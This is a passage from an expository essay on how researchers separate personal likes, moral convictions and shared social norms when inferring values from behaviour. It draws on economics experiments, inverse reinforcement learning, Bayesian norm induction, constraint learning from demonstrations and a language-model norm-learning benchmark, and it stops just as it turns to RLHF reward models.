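Norm scores can also show whether earlier estimates of altruism included something else. In *Measuring Socially Appropriate Social Preferences*, Carpenter and Robbett (2022) recruited 598 people through the online platform Prolific. 399 of them each made 45 choices between two ways of dividing money with another person, and the other 199 rated the same options using Krupka and Weber's method. In some choices the chooser would get more than the recipient either way, in some she would get less, and in the rest her decision determined who got more. One option always paid her more, and choosing the other could help or harm the recipient.

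Carpenter and Robbett fitted this formula:

(1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff + γ × N

The weight w takes one value when the recipient is better off than the chooser and another when the recipient is worse off. Setting γ to 0 gives a standard model of social preferences that includes inequity aversion as a special case.

About half the choosers had an excuse available. They could study each choice for as long as they liked, but once they pressed a button to continue, the computer might cut them off at any moment within ten seconds and pick the option that paid them more. A chooser who wanted the money could let the time run out, or take the money herself and let the recipient suspect the computer. The estimates below treat each group as one person:

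| | No excuse, norms left out | No excuse, norms included | Excuse, norms left out | Excuse, norms included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a better-off recipient | 0.076 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.096 |
| Weight on a worse-off recipient | 0.336 | 0.263 | 0.339 | 0.216 |
| Weight on norms (γ) | – | 26.5 | – | 49.3 |

Including the norm scores reduces the weight on worse-off recipients. According to Carpenter and Robbett, the typical person seems willing to give up about 52 cents to get a poorer person an extra dollar if the formula leaves out norms, but only about 32 cents if it includes them. The ratings explain why only this weight falls. When a chooser was ahead under both options and could pay to help, raters scored helping 0.82 higher than not helping. When she was behind under both, they scored helping 0.28 lower. People therefore tend to approve of helping a poorer person, and if the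 formula has no term for approval, the weight on the poorer person's payoff includes the effect of that approval.

The evidence for this reduction is much stronger in the group with an excuse (p < 0.001) than in the group without one (p = 0.058). In the group without an excuse, adding norms barely improves the fit, and the model without norms scores better under the stricter of two standard penalties for extra parameters. Carpenter and Robbett put the price of moving from a very inappropriate action to a very appropriate one at about 80 cents to a dollar, but their weights imply a wider range, from about 58 cents to 1.26 dollars, depending on the group and on who is ahead.

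Carpenter and Robbett also sort the choosers into types. When they leave norms out, they find the same three types as an earlier experiment in Zurich: strong altruists, moderate altruists and people who dislike being behind. Adding norms hardly changes who belongs to which type, but it changes what seems to motivate them. In the group without an excuse, strong altruists are 52% of the choosers. Their weight on a worse-off recipient hardly changes, from 0.55 to 0.53, and their weight on norms is close to zero. For the moderate altruists, 42% of the group, the weight on a worse-off recipient falls from 0.10 to −0.08, not significantly different from zero, and the weight on norms is 54. Carpenter and Robbett rename them norm followers. A campaign that changed what people consider appropriate should affect the norm followers much more than the strong altruists.

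When choosers had an excuse, the norm followers' weight on a worse-off recipient's payoff was −0.18, significantly below zero. Taken literally, this means they would pay to make a poor person poorer if nobody disapproved. More likely, the effects of the norm scores and the recipient's payoff are hard to separate in these choices, and overestimating the weight on the norm scores pushed the weight on the payoff below zero.

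Carpenter and Robbett tested whether everyone could be following norms but with different ideas of what the norm is. They simulated choosers who always took the option that one of the raters had scored higher. The simulated choosers put a weight of 0.98 on a worse-off recipient without an excuse and 0.88 with one, far above the real weights of about 0.34. Once the formula included the average norm scores, almost all of the simulated choosers' apparent concern for payoffs disappeared, whereas real choosers kept some of theirs. So the real choosers weren't just doing what they thought others considered appropriate.

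But the simulation uses guesses about other people's ratings, so it can't show whether choosers were following their own consciences. A man with no convictions who wants to fit in will look like a norm follower. A woman who believes she must help others whatever anyone thinks will look like a strong altruist with no interest in norms, so the weights that Carpenter and Robbett attribute to altruism probably include some moral concern.

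### Asking for a person's own view

The obvious remedy is to ask each person both questions. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, had people rate the possible actions in four games twice, once by society's opinion and once by their own. The games were a dictator game, one with a tax, an ultimatum game and a game in which an outsider could punish unfairness. About four weeks later, Bašić and Verrina invited the same people to a laboratory to play the games, which they hadn't told them they would do.

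The two ratings were correlated but differed substantially for many individuals, so choices could reveal a separate weight for each. Both ratings predicted behaviour, as did money. In most comparisons, a formula with both ratings did better than one with either alone, even after a penalty for the extra term. In nearly all the others, the best formula used only people's own views.

Bašić and Verrina also had other people observe some participants' decisions. Across the four games combined, the weight on society's opinion rose, while the weight on people's own views stayed about the same. We would expect this if the first weight measures a wish for approval and the second measures something closer to conscience. To check whether participants were only trying to impress the experimenter, Bašić and Verrina ran a version in which not even the experimenter could link decisions to names. The weight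 on people's own views did not differ significantly from its value in ordinary private play.

A person might also call an action right because she likes its result, just as someone who loves steak may find reasons to approve of eating it. The score for moral concern would then partly measure liking. Bašić and Verrina reply that if the ratings only reflected how much people wanted each outcome, money and society's opinion should add little to the predictions, but both add a good deal. Some people also gave their highest rating for appropriateness to an action they would be unlikely to want for its own sake. These are good reasons to think the ratings don't measure only liking, though liking may still influence them.

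Leaving four weeks between the rating and the game also doesn't show whether the moral belief or the habit of sharing came first. Someone who has shared for years out of habit may have come to believe that sharing is right. Her rating would predict her choice even if the belief had no effect on it. Still, of the measures economists have used here, people's own ratings come closest to measuring moral concern. Researchers can't pay people for accurate ratings, because only the person herself knows the answer.

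### Learning what a value means before learning its weight

Building software that acts on a person's values involves the same two steps. A journey across a city involves dozens of choices, which create too many possible routes for anyone to rate them all. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) therefore train one set of models to supply the scores and then infer the weights from behaviour.

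A value alignment function gives each option a number for how well it serves one named value, such as sustainability. A grounding function lists these numbers for all the values, and people in a society are assumed to roughly agree on them. A value system function combines the numbers into one person's ranking of the options. In principle it can combine them in many ways, but the algorithm uses a weighted sum with no negative weights.

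In their example, a driver can go through the city centre or take the highway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability values the city route at −5.6 and the highway at −5.4, so he takes the highway, even though it is slower and efficiency matters more to him. He would switch to the city route if he gave efficiency more than about 2.67 times the weight of sustainability, so from one highway trip we can infer only that his ratio is below about 2.67.

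The first stage of the algorithm learns the scores, one value at a time. It learns them from pairs of routes, each with a number between 0 and 1 for how much better the first route serves the value. For sustainability, 0.5 means the two are equally good, and a number near 1 means the first is far better. The number follows the logit formula, with sustainability in place of utility. The algorithm uses these comparisons rather than ordinary behaviour because a driver who always takes his favourite route reveals nothing about how he ranks the others. A neural network estimates a score for each stretch of road and adds up the scores along each route. The algorithm then adjusts the network until its predictions match the numbers.

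Knowing only which route is greener would not be enough to determine the weight, because doubling every sustainability score leaves the order of the routes unchanged but halves the weight needed to explain the same driving. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the numbers and the fit are perfect, and a chain of comparisons connects all the compared routes, then each route's learned score differs from its true score only by a shared constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

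The second stage estimates one driver's weights from his routes, using a method called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning:

1. Start with arbitrary weights and combine the learned scores into a total for each stretch of road.
2. Work out how a driver with those totals would behave, if he usually but not always chose the better option.
3. Compare how often this imaginary driver and the real one take each turn.
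4. Change the weights to reduce the difference, and repeat.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both stages on simulated people. In one simulation, firefighters balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives almost regardless of the consequences). The learned scores ranked more than 98% of test pairs correctly, and the estimated weights for six kinds of firefighter were within 0.002 of the true ones.

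The other simulation used part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Here the first stage worked almost perfectly, but the second often found the wrong weights:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Estimated weights | Pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
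| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.02, 0.57 | 98% |

The driver in the top row doesn't care about sustainability, but the estimate gives it 15% of the weight. Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so efficiency and sustainability are correlated. The estimated weights lead to the same routes as the true ones, apart from ties, so watching the driver for longer would not correct them. But the estimated weights would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether he would accept a slower journey to save fuel.

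The scores also require a lot of supervision. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used 10,000 compared pairs for the firefighters and 7,000 for the roads, and a simulation supplied an exact number for each. If a value is a weighted sum of known features, then in theory it's enough to have one more route than there are features, as long as the routes are well chosen. In practice, nobody knows in advance whether the value has that form. They suggest that people could instead rate each route on a scale and that the algorithm could convert the ratings into the numbers it needs. The choice of scale would then matter. A pair of routes rated 4 and 2 gets 0.88, while the same pair rated 8 and 4 on a scale twice as fine gets 0.98. The second scale doubles the learned differences in sustainability and halves the estimated weight for the same driver.

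The experiments used only simulated agents. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention testing a similar method on real data for single decisions, but not for sequences of decisions. The simulated agents also follow the assumed formula, in which needs and goals other than the named values matter only when two options tie. If a real driver chose a road to pass a favourite bakery, the method would raise the weights on whichever values happened to favour that road.

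The names of the values don't separate likes from moral concerns either. The algorithm treats comfort, which is clearly something a person likes, the same way as sustainability, which is usually a moral matter. The scores reflect a shared understanding of each value, so they can't represent a driver's own view of what sustainability requires. The weight on sustainability is her own, since it comes from her driving. But she may drive sustainably out of conviction or because she worries about what her neighbours think, and her routes would give the same weight in both cases.

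### Faces, actions and statements

People can want something they don't enjoy, as some addicts do. *Wanting vs Liking*, by Nesov, Byrnes and Muehlhauser, lists several essays on this difference. One of them, a proposal for AI systems that learn what people value, adds a third attitude, approving, and suggests a separate source of evidence for each. Liking is the pleasure a person feels, and a camera could estimate it from her face. Wanting is what moves her to act, and inverse reinforcement learning could estimate it from her behaviour. Approving is what she thinks she should do, and she could state it as a number.

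For a household robot, this would mean defining the possible states of a living room, filming the owner's face, watching what she does and asking how much she approves of each state. A programmer would then convert the three sets of results to a common scale. A man on a diet might smile at a cake and eat it while saying that he disapproves. If the robot only watched him eat, it might keep buying cake, so it would also record his smile and his stated disapproval.

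The proposal did not include an experiment, and it left even a small questionnaire study for later. It cites research suggesting that faces and body language indicate pleasure and pain, and that software can classify expressions well enough, but nobody had collected all three kinds of evidence about the same situations and compared them. It argues that the three attitudes are distinct by giving examples of each possible combination, such as exercise that a person approves of and enjoys but rarely starts. These examples show that a person can have any of the attitudes without the others, but they do not show that a camera, a record of behaviour and a questionnaire would measure the attitudes separately.

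Using behaviour to measure wanting is a particular weakness. If a woman refuses steak because she disapproves of killing, the refusal lowers her estimated "wanting", which is really her total utility. Approval then counts twice, once in her statements and once in her behaviour. It would be better to treat her expressions and statements as scores and use her behaviour to find their weights, as in the other cases. Putting all three measures on a common scale beforehand discards information about those weights, because it makes a mild moral preference about furniture look as large as a strong one about meat.

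Her facial expression may reflect more than liking. Someone who enjoys the taste of steak may wince from guilt, and someone who dislikes her host's cooking may smile. If she says what she thinks the questioner wants to hear, her statements have the same ambiguity as Krupka and Weber's ratings. Bašić and Verrina's questions are better because they ask separately for her own opinion and for society's.

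### How long a choice takes

Response times don't require a separate questionnaire or camera, since a computer can record them along with the choices. They are useful because a slow choice is often a close one. In the drift-diffusion model, a person deciding whether to accept an offer accumulates evidence for and against it. The evidence drifts at an average rate v, positive if she values the offer more than the alternative, with random noise on top. She accepts when it reaches a and refuses when it reaches −a. If the noise has a standard size of 1:

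P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))
average time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The first line is the logit rule, with v as the difference in utility and 2a as the reliability parameter β. How often she accepts determines a times v, and her average time then determines a divided by v, which together give a and v. We can't distinguish a careful person with a weak preference from a hasty person with a strong one by their choices alone.

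Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, applied a model of this kind to people choosing between real sums of money for themselves and for someone else. The drift was a weighted sum of the two payoffs. The model explained why generous choices are sometimes slower than selfish ones without assuming that people have to overcome a selfish impulse. It also implied that when people value their own money more than another person's, some generous choices may be errors.

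Suppose a woman values her own dollars at 1 and a stranger's at 0.2. Giving up 10 dollars so that he gets 30 is worth −10 + 6 = −4 to her, so she would rather refuse. Let the drift be a tenth of that, −0.4. If a is 1.5, she gives 23% of the time and takes about 2 seconds on average. If she is in a hurry and a is only 0.75, she gives 35% of the time and takes about half a second. Her weights haven't changed. She gives more often because she makes more mistakes when she hurries, though her quick generosity might look like an instinct to be kind.

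However, response times don't reveal how much of a total comes from liking and how much from moral concern. If both affect the drift from the start, the response time depends only on their sum. Hutcherson and colleagues could estimate a separate weight for each person's money because the payoffs supplied the scores. But the weight on the stranger's money could come from affection, conscience or a wish for approval.

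Calling a generous choice an error also assumes that the scores include every reason the woman had for making it. Suppose she gives to one stranger in five because she believes those particular people deserve help. If the formula includes only dollars, it will count those gifts as errors.

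## Treating what people share as norms and what differs as likes

A woman eating at a cafeteria in a foreign country finishes her meal and carries her tray across the room to a return station. She may like tidying up after herself, or she may know that people there expect one another to return their trays. We could watch her for a week and still not know which. But if most of the other diners do the same, the expectation is the more likely explanation, because it would be a strange coincidence if they all enjoyed returning their trays.

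Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people use this kind of reasoning to work out the norms in an unfamiliar place. They assume that a norm affects everyone in the same situation, while desires differ from person to person. An observer who accepts this needs to see what several people do, but doesn't need ratings, payoffs or special menus.

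### From one tray to four

Suppose an observer thinks the cafeteria has a 50% chance of having a norm of returning trays. He also thinks that 10% of people want to return their trays and always do, and that the other 90% return them 70% of the time if the norm exists and never if it doesn't. He would then expect 73% of people to return their trays if there is a norm (the 10%, plus 70% of the 90%), and 10% if there isn't.

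Now suppose one person returns a tray. A return is 7.3 times as likely with a norm as without one, so by Bayes' rule the odds of a norm rise from even to 7.3 to 1, a probability of 0.88. If three out of four people return their trays, each return multiplies the odds by 7.3. The tray left on the table multiplies them by 0.3, because 27% of people leave trays when there is a norm and 90% do when there isn't. The odds are then about 117 to 1, a probability of 0.99.

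The observer also learns what each person probably wants. After one person returns a tray, the chance that this person wanted to return it is 0.24. After three out of four people return their trays, the chance falls to 0.14 for each of the three, because the norm now explains most of what they did.

| What the observer sees | Chance that the norm exists | Chance that a given returner wanted to |
|---|---|---|
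| One person returns a tray | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Three people out of four return trays | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| One person returns a tray on each of four visits | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The last row assumes that a person's desires stay the same from visit to visit. Someone who returns her tray every time is probably one of the few who like doing it, since a person who only complied with a norm would probably have skipped at least once. Four returns by the same person are therefore weaker evidence of a norm than a single return, while four returns by four different people would raise the norm's probability above 0.999.

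### Three ways a norm could work

In the example, a norm changes what people do without changing what they want. Tan and Ong consider this possibility and two others. A norm might affect desires as well as actions, so that some people come to want to return their trays and others do it only because they should. Or it might affect actions only through desires, so that everyone who returns a tray wants to.

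These possibilities can produce exactly the same behaviour. In each row below, 10% of people want to return their trays when there is no norm, and 73% return them when there is one:

| What the norm affects | Want to return, given a norm | Others who return, given a norm | Chance of a norm after one return | Chance that the returner wanted to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 10% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.24 |
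| Desires and actions | 40% | 55% | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Actions only through desires | 73% | 0% | 0.88 | 1.00 |

An observer can therefore be confident about the norm and still have no idea how many people like following it, and he can't find out which row is right by counting more trays.

Tan and Ong recruited 200 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, to find out which account people have in mind when they judge others. Participants read about two scenes. In the first, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table, and Casey, who has been watching, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the second, Avery tosses a crumpled piece of paper on the street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up.

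Some participants estimated how likely the norm and the desires were to begin with, and how people would act with and without them. These estimates gave each model its numbers, like the 10% and 70% above. About 50 other participants in each scene judged how likely the norm and the desires were after each possible action. Tan and Ong then calculated the correlation between these judgements and each model's predictions:

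| Model | Tray scene | Littering scene |
|---|---|---|
| Norm affects desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norm affects actions only | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norm affects actions only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only, no norm | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only, no desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The three main models ranked in opposite orders in the two scenes. Each scene had only eight average judgements to predict, so differences of a few hundredths between models mean little. In the tray scene, a model in which norms have no effect did as well as the model in which they affect both desires and actions.

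Tan and Ong nevertheless favour the model in which a norm affects both desires and actions. Their better evidence comes from the estimates they used to set up the models. Participants thought that people's desires depended on whether there was a norm, which counts against the model in which a norm affects only actions. They also thought that a norm would make compliance more likely even among people with the same desire, which counts against the model in which a norm affects only desires. If participants were right about themselves and their neighbours, norms partly shape what people like, and an observer who treats norms and likes as separate will overestimate or underestimate the norm's effect.

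The littering scene suggests why the models differ. When Avery drops the paper, the model that works only through desires attributes this to Avery wanting to drop it, so its estimate that a norm exists hardly falls. Participants lowered their estimates more. Tan and Ong suggest that a prohibition's direct effect on actions is easier to see because prohibitions usually conflict with what people want.

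Many participants were already certain of both norms before they saw anyone act, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people can discover a norm. Each scene also had only one person who could comply and one who could object, so participants never had to reason from the behavior of several people, as with three trays out of four.

### Group averages and individual weights

A norm that either exists or doesn't is a crude description of how people treat one another. Two years before Tan and Ong, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, had modelled something more graded: how much weight people put on other people's welfare, and how a child might learn this by watching adults. A person's utility in their model is:

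(1 − γ) × her own welfare + γ × the sum, over everyone else, of (α × that person's welfare)

Here γ is how much she cares about others in general, and α is how much she values one particular person. Her α for each person comes mostly from the weights she gives to a few kinds of relationship: kin, members of her own group, people who return her favours, members of a wider cooperative community, and all people. Her cousin gets the weight for kin plus the weights for any other categories he belongs to. An observer who knows these weights can predict how she will treat a cousin the observer has never heard of.

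Each person's weights vary around the average of her group, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the group's norm. The observer has to infer the average and the individual weights together. Suppose he has learned that people in a group give strangers an average weight of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05. One woman's own choices suggest a weight of 0.50, but he has seen few of them, so the standard error is 0.10. Combining the two in the usual way (and ignoring the model's rule that the weights add up to one), he estimates 0.18. If sixteen times as many choices still suggested 0.50, he would estimate 0.42. He therefore takes her at first for a slightly generous member of her group, and sees how unusual she is only after watching many more choices.

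Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in simulations, without human participants. Each simulation had 20 agents in two groups, and the learner observed up to 2,000 decisions, most of them by its own kin and group. It soon recovered the weights of the agents it saw most, but its estimates for the other group remained very uncertain. It quickly identified who belonged to the cooperative community, but was slower and less accurate at identifying which pairs exchanged favours.

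The "norm" in this model is an average of what people value for any reason. If parents everywhere favour their children out of love, the group will have a high average weight on kin, whether or not anyone thinks it a duty. The model has a separate term for attachment to a particular person, which can help an observer distinguish fondness from principle. A woman who helps all her relatives equally seems to follow a principle about kin, while one who helps only her brother seems to be fond of him. But α is the sum of the attachment and the principles, so for a woman whose brother is her only relative, the split is as arbitrary as it was for the steak. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set the attachments by hand in their simulations rather than inferring them from choices.

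They also use attachments to explain how values change, since a like for one person can become a moral principle about many. In one of their examples, Huckleberry Finn grows fond of Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck's old principles no longer fit his feelings, so he comes to value other Black people too.

People seem to learn about each other's motives in this graded way. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had participants make repeated choices between two ways of paying themselves and a partner, or predict a partner's choices. A Bayesian model with continuous weights fitted the predictions better than both non-Bayesian alternatives and over 15,000 models that sorted people into types. Most choosers put some weight on a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much on their own.

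Participants were wrong about what people have in common. Before seeing any choices, they expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, but the choosers minded being ahead more. An observer who starts with the wrong average will misread individuals until he has seen enough of them. Stanley and colleagues deliberately left norms out of their utility function, so the weight on a stranger's payoff could reflect affection, conscience or both.

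### Learning rules by watching others

Tan Zhi-Xuan, the Tan of Tan and Ong, later applied the idea of shared norms to software agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024). The agents live in a simulated orchard and eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. Some norms prohibit actions, such as taking apples from another agent's territory. Others require actions, such as cleaning the river when it is more than 30% polluted, if cleaning is the agent's job.

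A newcomer watches three experienced agents who follow five norms. It starts with a list of 68 possible norms and gives each a low probability. It assumes that the others plan sensibly, want apples and dislike effort. If an agent passes up apples within easy reach, the newcomer raises the probability of a rule against taking them. It identifies most of the five norms within 300 steps, compared with millions for methods that learn habits by trial and error.

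The newcomer also learned many rules that nobody was following:

| Share of the 300 steps completed | Real norms it had learned | Share of the norms it had learned that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 57% | 43% |
| 75% | 79% | 34% |
| 100% | 83% | 32% |

By the end, the newcomer held about thirteen rules, about four of them real. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, 6% of the newcomer's rules were real. Watching longer helped it find the real norms but did not help it reject false ones.

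Oldenburg and Tan found two reasons for this. The first is that some of the 68 rules overlap, and because the newcomer evaluates each separately, evidence for one also counts as evidence for the other. The second, which matters more here, is that agents kept cleaning the river, so it was never more than 55% polluted and nobody had the chance to move when it was. The newcomer saw no one move at such times and concluded that doing so was against the rules.

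The newcomer made the opposite mistake with one real norm. Farmers had to pay the cleaners in apples, but they often couldn't catch up with a cleaner to do so. After 300 steps the newcomer gave this norm a probability of only 0.4, apparently because it took the failures as evidence that no such duty existed.

In another experiment, three agents started with no norms and learned only from one another. Each tried out rules it thought might exist, and the others took this as evidence for those rules. The group settled on shared norms, many of which served no purpose. So a common habit that an observer mistakes for a norm may later become one if enough people make the same mistake and act on it.

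### Constraints common to many tasks

Roboticists have a similar problem. A kitchen robot should avoid breaking plates whether it is making toast or washing up, and nobody wants to write out every such rule. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes a program that infers these rules from safe demonstrations of several tasks. The program is given a way to score performance on each task, so it can search for ways of doing the task that score better than the demonstrator's. It treats those as unsafe, on the assumption that the demonstrator would otherwise have chosen them.

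This is like knowing in advance that a woman likes steak better than lentils. If she still orders lentils, something other than taste must be stopping her from ordering steak. The observer can separate likes from rules because he starts with the likes and attributes whatever they don't explain to a rule.

An observer who sees people do only one task will attribute too much of their behavior to shared norms. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a simulated robot in a maze whose walls it can pass through at a penalty. From demonstrations of a single task, the method learned imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning from each task separately and averaging the ten results also failed. When the method learned from all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the real walls,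 because places that one demonstrator had no reason to visit lay on another's route.

Kim and colleagues prove that a rule can be recovered exactly if there are as many distinct demonstrators as there are combinations of position and move. Even a six-by-six grid with five possible moves would need 180. Each demonstrator must also behave optimally, the rule must actually restrict each of them, and no demonstrator's behaviour can be a mixture of the others'. They consider these conditions too demanding, and show instead that a rule learned from enough varied tasks will keep new tasks of the same sort safe on average.

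Their method still needs to know the reward for each task. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), Lindner, Chen and colleagues avoid this requirement by treating only demonstrated behavior and mixtures of it as safe. They report that the resulting constraints transferred safely to new tasks in simple grids and a driving simulation. Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted in this way may do very badly at anything new. Both could be right, because constraints that forbid too much can keep a learner safe while making it perform badly.

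More recent methods often still assume that rewards are known, as in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) and *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026). Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) instead infer individual preferences and shared constraints together in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. They simulated 20 journeys by two travellers across a small grid with grass, rocks and water. One traveller liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The program had no record of who made which journey. It repeatedly sorted the journeys into groups, estimated each group's tastes, and marked a square as forbidden if ruling it out made all the journeys sufficiently more likely.

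The program correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither traveller had visited. More journeys by travellers with the same tastes would probably not have corrected this, but a third traveller who liked plain ground might have. The program could distinguish a rule from a taste only if the travellers' tastes differed enough that at least one of them crossed each permitted square.

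### Shared tastes and solitary convictions

People often share tastes; nearly everyone likes sweetness, for example. Suppose three out of four diners take a free dessert, and an observer applies the numbers from the tray example. He will be 99% sure that a norm requires people to take dessert. If he instead knows that 90% of people want dessert, his estimate of the chance of a norm will fall from 50% to 27%, because one diner refused, and hardly anyone would refuse if there were a norm.

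An observer in an unfamiliar place may not know how common a desire is. In the tray example, suppose he thinks it equally likely that 10% or 73% of people want to return their trays. After seeing three of four diners return them, he gives the norm a probability of 0.61, compared with 0.99 if he knew the figure was 10%. If he watches thousands more diners and 73% return their trays, the probability goes back to 0.5, where he started. He would see the same return rate in a place where 10% of people want to return trays and a norm persuades many others as in a place with no norm where 73% want to. This is the same problem as in the steak example, but for a whole cafeteria. The method separates norms from likes only if the observer already knows how widely people share those likes.

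Comparing groups can help tell shared likes from norms. People like sweetness almost everywhere, while the custom of returning trays varies from country to country. But tastes vary between countries too, so a visitor who saw everyone at lunch eat chillies could mistake a local taste for a local rule.

An observer makes the opposite mistake about a vegetarian who eats among people with no objection to meat. As with Krupka and Weber's norm scores, no norm can explain her refusal, so the observer attributes it to taste, even if no one else there holds a firmer conviction. The first people to refuse a practice that everyone else accepts will likewise all seem to have odd tastes.

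Like those scores, even a correct inference about a norm shows what a group expects rather than what anyone's conscience requires. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a definition from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri that separates descriptive norms from social norms. People follow a descriptive norm, such as a fashion, because they expect others to do the same. For a social norm, they must also believe that others think they ought to follow it. Seeing everybody do something is good evidence that people expect others to do it, but weak evidence that they believe others think they ought to.

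### Rebukes and costly compliance

Objections are better evidence than common behavior that people think others ought to do something, because people rarely object to a stranger's tastes. Suppose that when a diner leaves her tray, someone complains 30% of the time if there is a norm and 3% of the time if there isn't, whatever people like. If an observer still puts the probability of a norm at 0.5 after seeing thousands of trays, a single complaint raises it to 0.91. In Tan and Ong's experiment, participants thought a norm was less likely after Bailey left the tray, but more likely if Casey then asked Bailey to return it.

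According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), choosing one action over another is normative if people by convention encourage that choice or discourage the alternative. Something that everyone does can therefore be a convention without being a norm. A later version, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), emphasises that a rebuke also informs everyone who sees or hears about it.

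A complaint can have causes other than a norm. Casey may just like a tidy room, or may hold a grudge against Bailey. After seeing the request, participants in Tan and Ong's study thought it more likely that Casey personally wanted the tray returned, so they did not attribute the request entirely to the norm. Complaints from several people with no common interest would be more convincing. If a rule is so well established that nobody breaks it, there may be no complaints to observe. One research question in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) is how to detect a prohibition that nobody enforces.

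*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models use both kinds of evidence. A model controls a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place, where the other characters follow an arbitrary rule, such as using a particular door. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red cross that everybody can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule, then must complete new tasks without breaking it. Because the rules are arbitrary, a model can't succeed by recalling familiar manners.

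In the place where it had learned the rule, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, rising to 90.7% when Li and colleagues told it the rule, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule. The human figure was 88%, though it counts only the best performance on each of 25 rules. People said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on that and their own mistakes. The models learned most from their own violations, less from other characters' violations and almost nothing from compliance. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that characters had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Others broke this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but the model dropped it only after being penalized itself.

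Li and colleagues also checked whether a model would mistake a shared habit for a rule. They took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other characters an unrelated habit that nobody was punished for lacking. The model never named the habit as the rule, and it still scored 100% on six of the eight. So a learner can tell habits from rules when penalties are public and immediate, though real disapproval is often slower and quieter.

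Compliance can also be stronger evidence of a norm when it takes more effort. Suppose the cafeteria moves its return station to another floor. The share of people who want to return their trays falls from 10% to 2%, and the share of the others who would comply with a norm falls from 70% to 40%. Seeing one person return a tray now raises the probability of a norm from 0.5 to 0.95, compared with 0.88 before the move. People seem to make similar adjustments. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants judged how close two characters were from whether they shared something, and the strength of their inferences depended on the characters' desires and the effort involved.

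The calculation works only because it assumes that a liking for tidiness fades faster with distance than a sense of duty does. That assumption may be reasonable for trays, but some people like pastries enough to queue for an hour to buy one. A sacrifice shows that a motive is strong, but the observer can't rule out a like without knowing how strong likes could be.

Other people's rebukes can't show whether a vegetarian among meat-eaters avoids meat out of conscience or taste, since nobody there would scold her for eating steak. If she goes hungry at a banquet that serves only meat, her refusal could come from strong conviction or strong disgust. Refusing to buy steak for a guest would be better evidence of conscience, but an observer who counts only what people share as norms would have to treat even that as a personal preference about what others eat.

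## Splitting the pairwise judgements that train language models

Chatbot developers also learn from many people at once, but they rarely try to tell norms from likes. They usually fit a single score to everyone's judgements. A judge reads a request and two possible answers, and picks the better one. Suppose the request is for a wedding toast, and one draft is funny but mocks the groom's first wife, while the other is kind but a little flat. A judge who picks the kind draft may think the joke is cruel, or she may just not find it funny, but the record contains only her choice.

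Developers use many such records to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score. The scores predict judges' choices by the logit rule, just as utilities predicted orders of steak. If the funny toast scores 0.2 and the kind one 1.2, the model predicts that 73% of judges will pick the kind one. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. Here it is 0.31 if she picks the kind toast and 1.31 if she picks the funny one. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

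*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity, her mood, or whether she was thinking about taste or ethics.

### Ranking by Borda count

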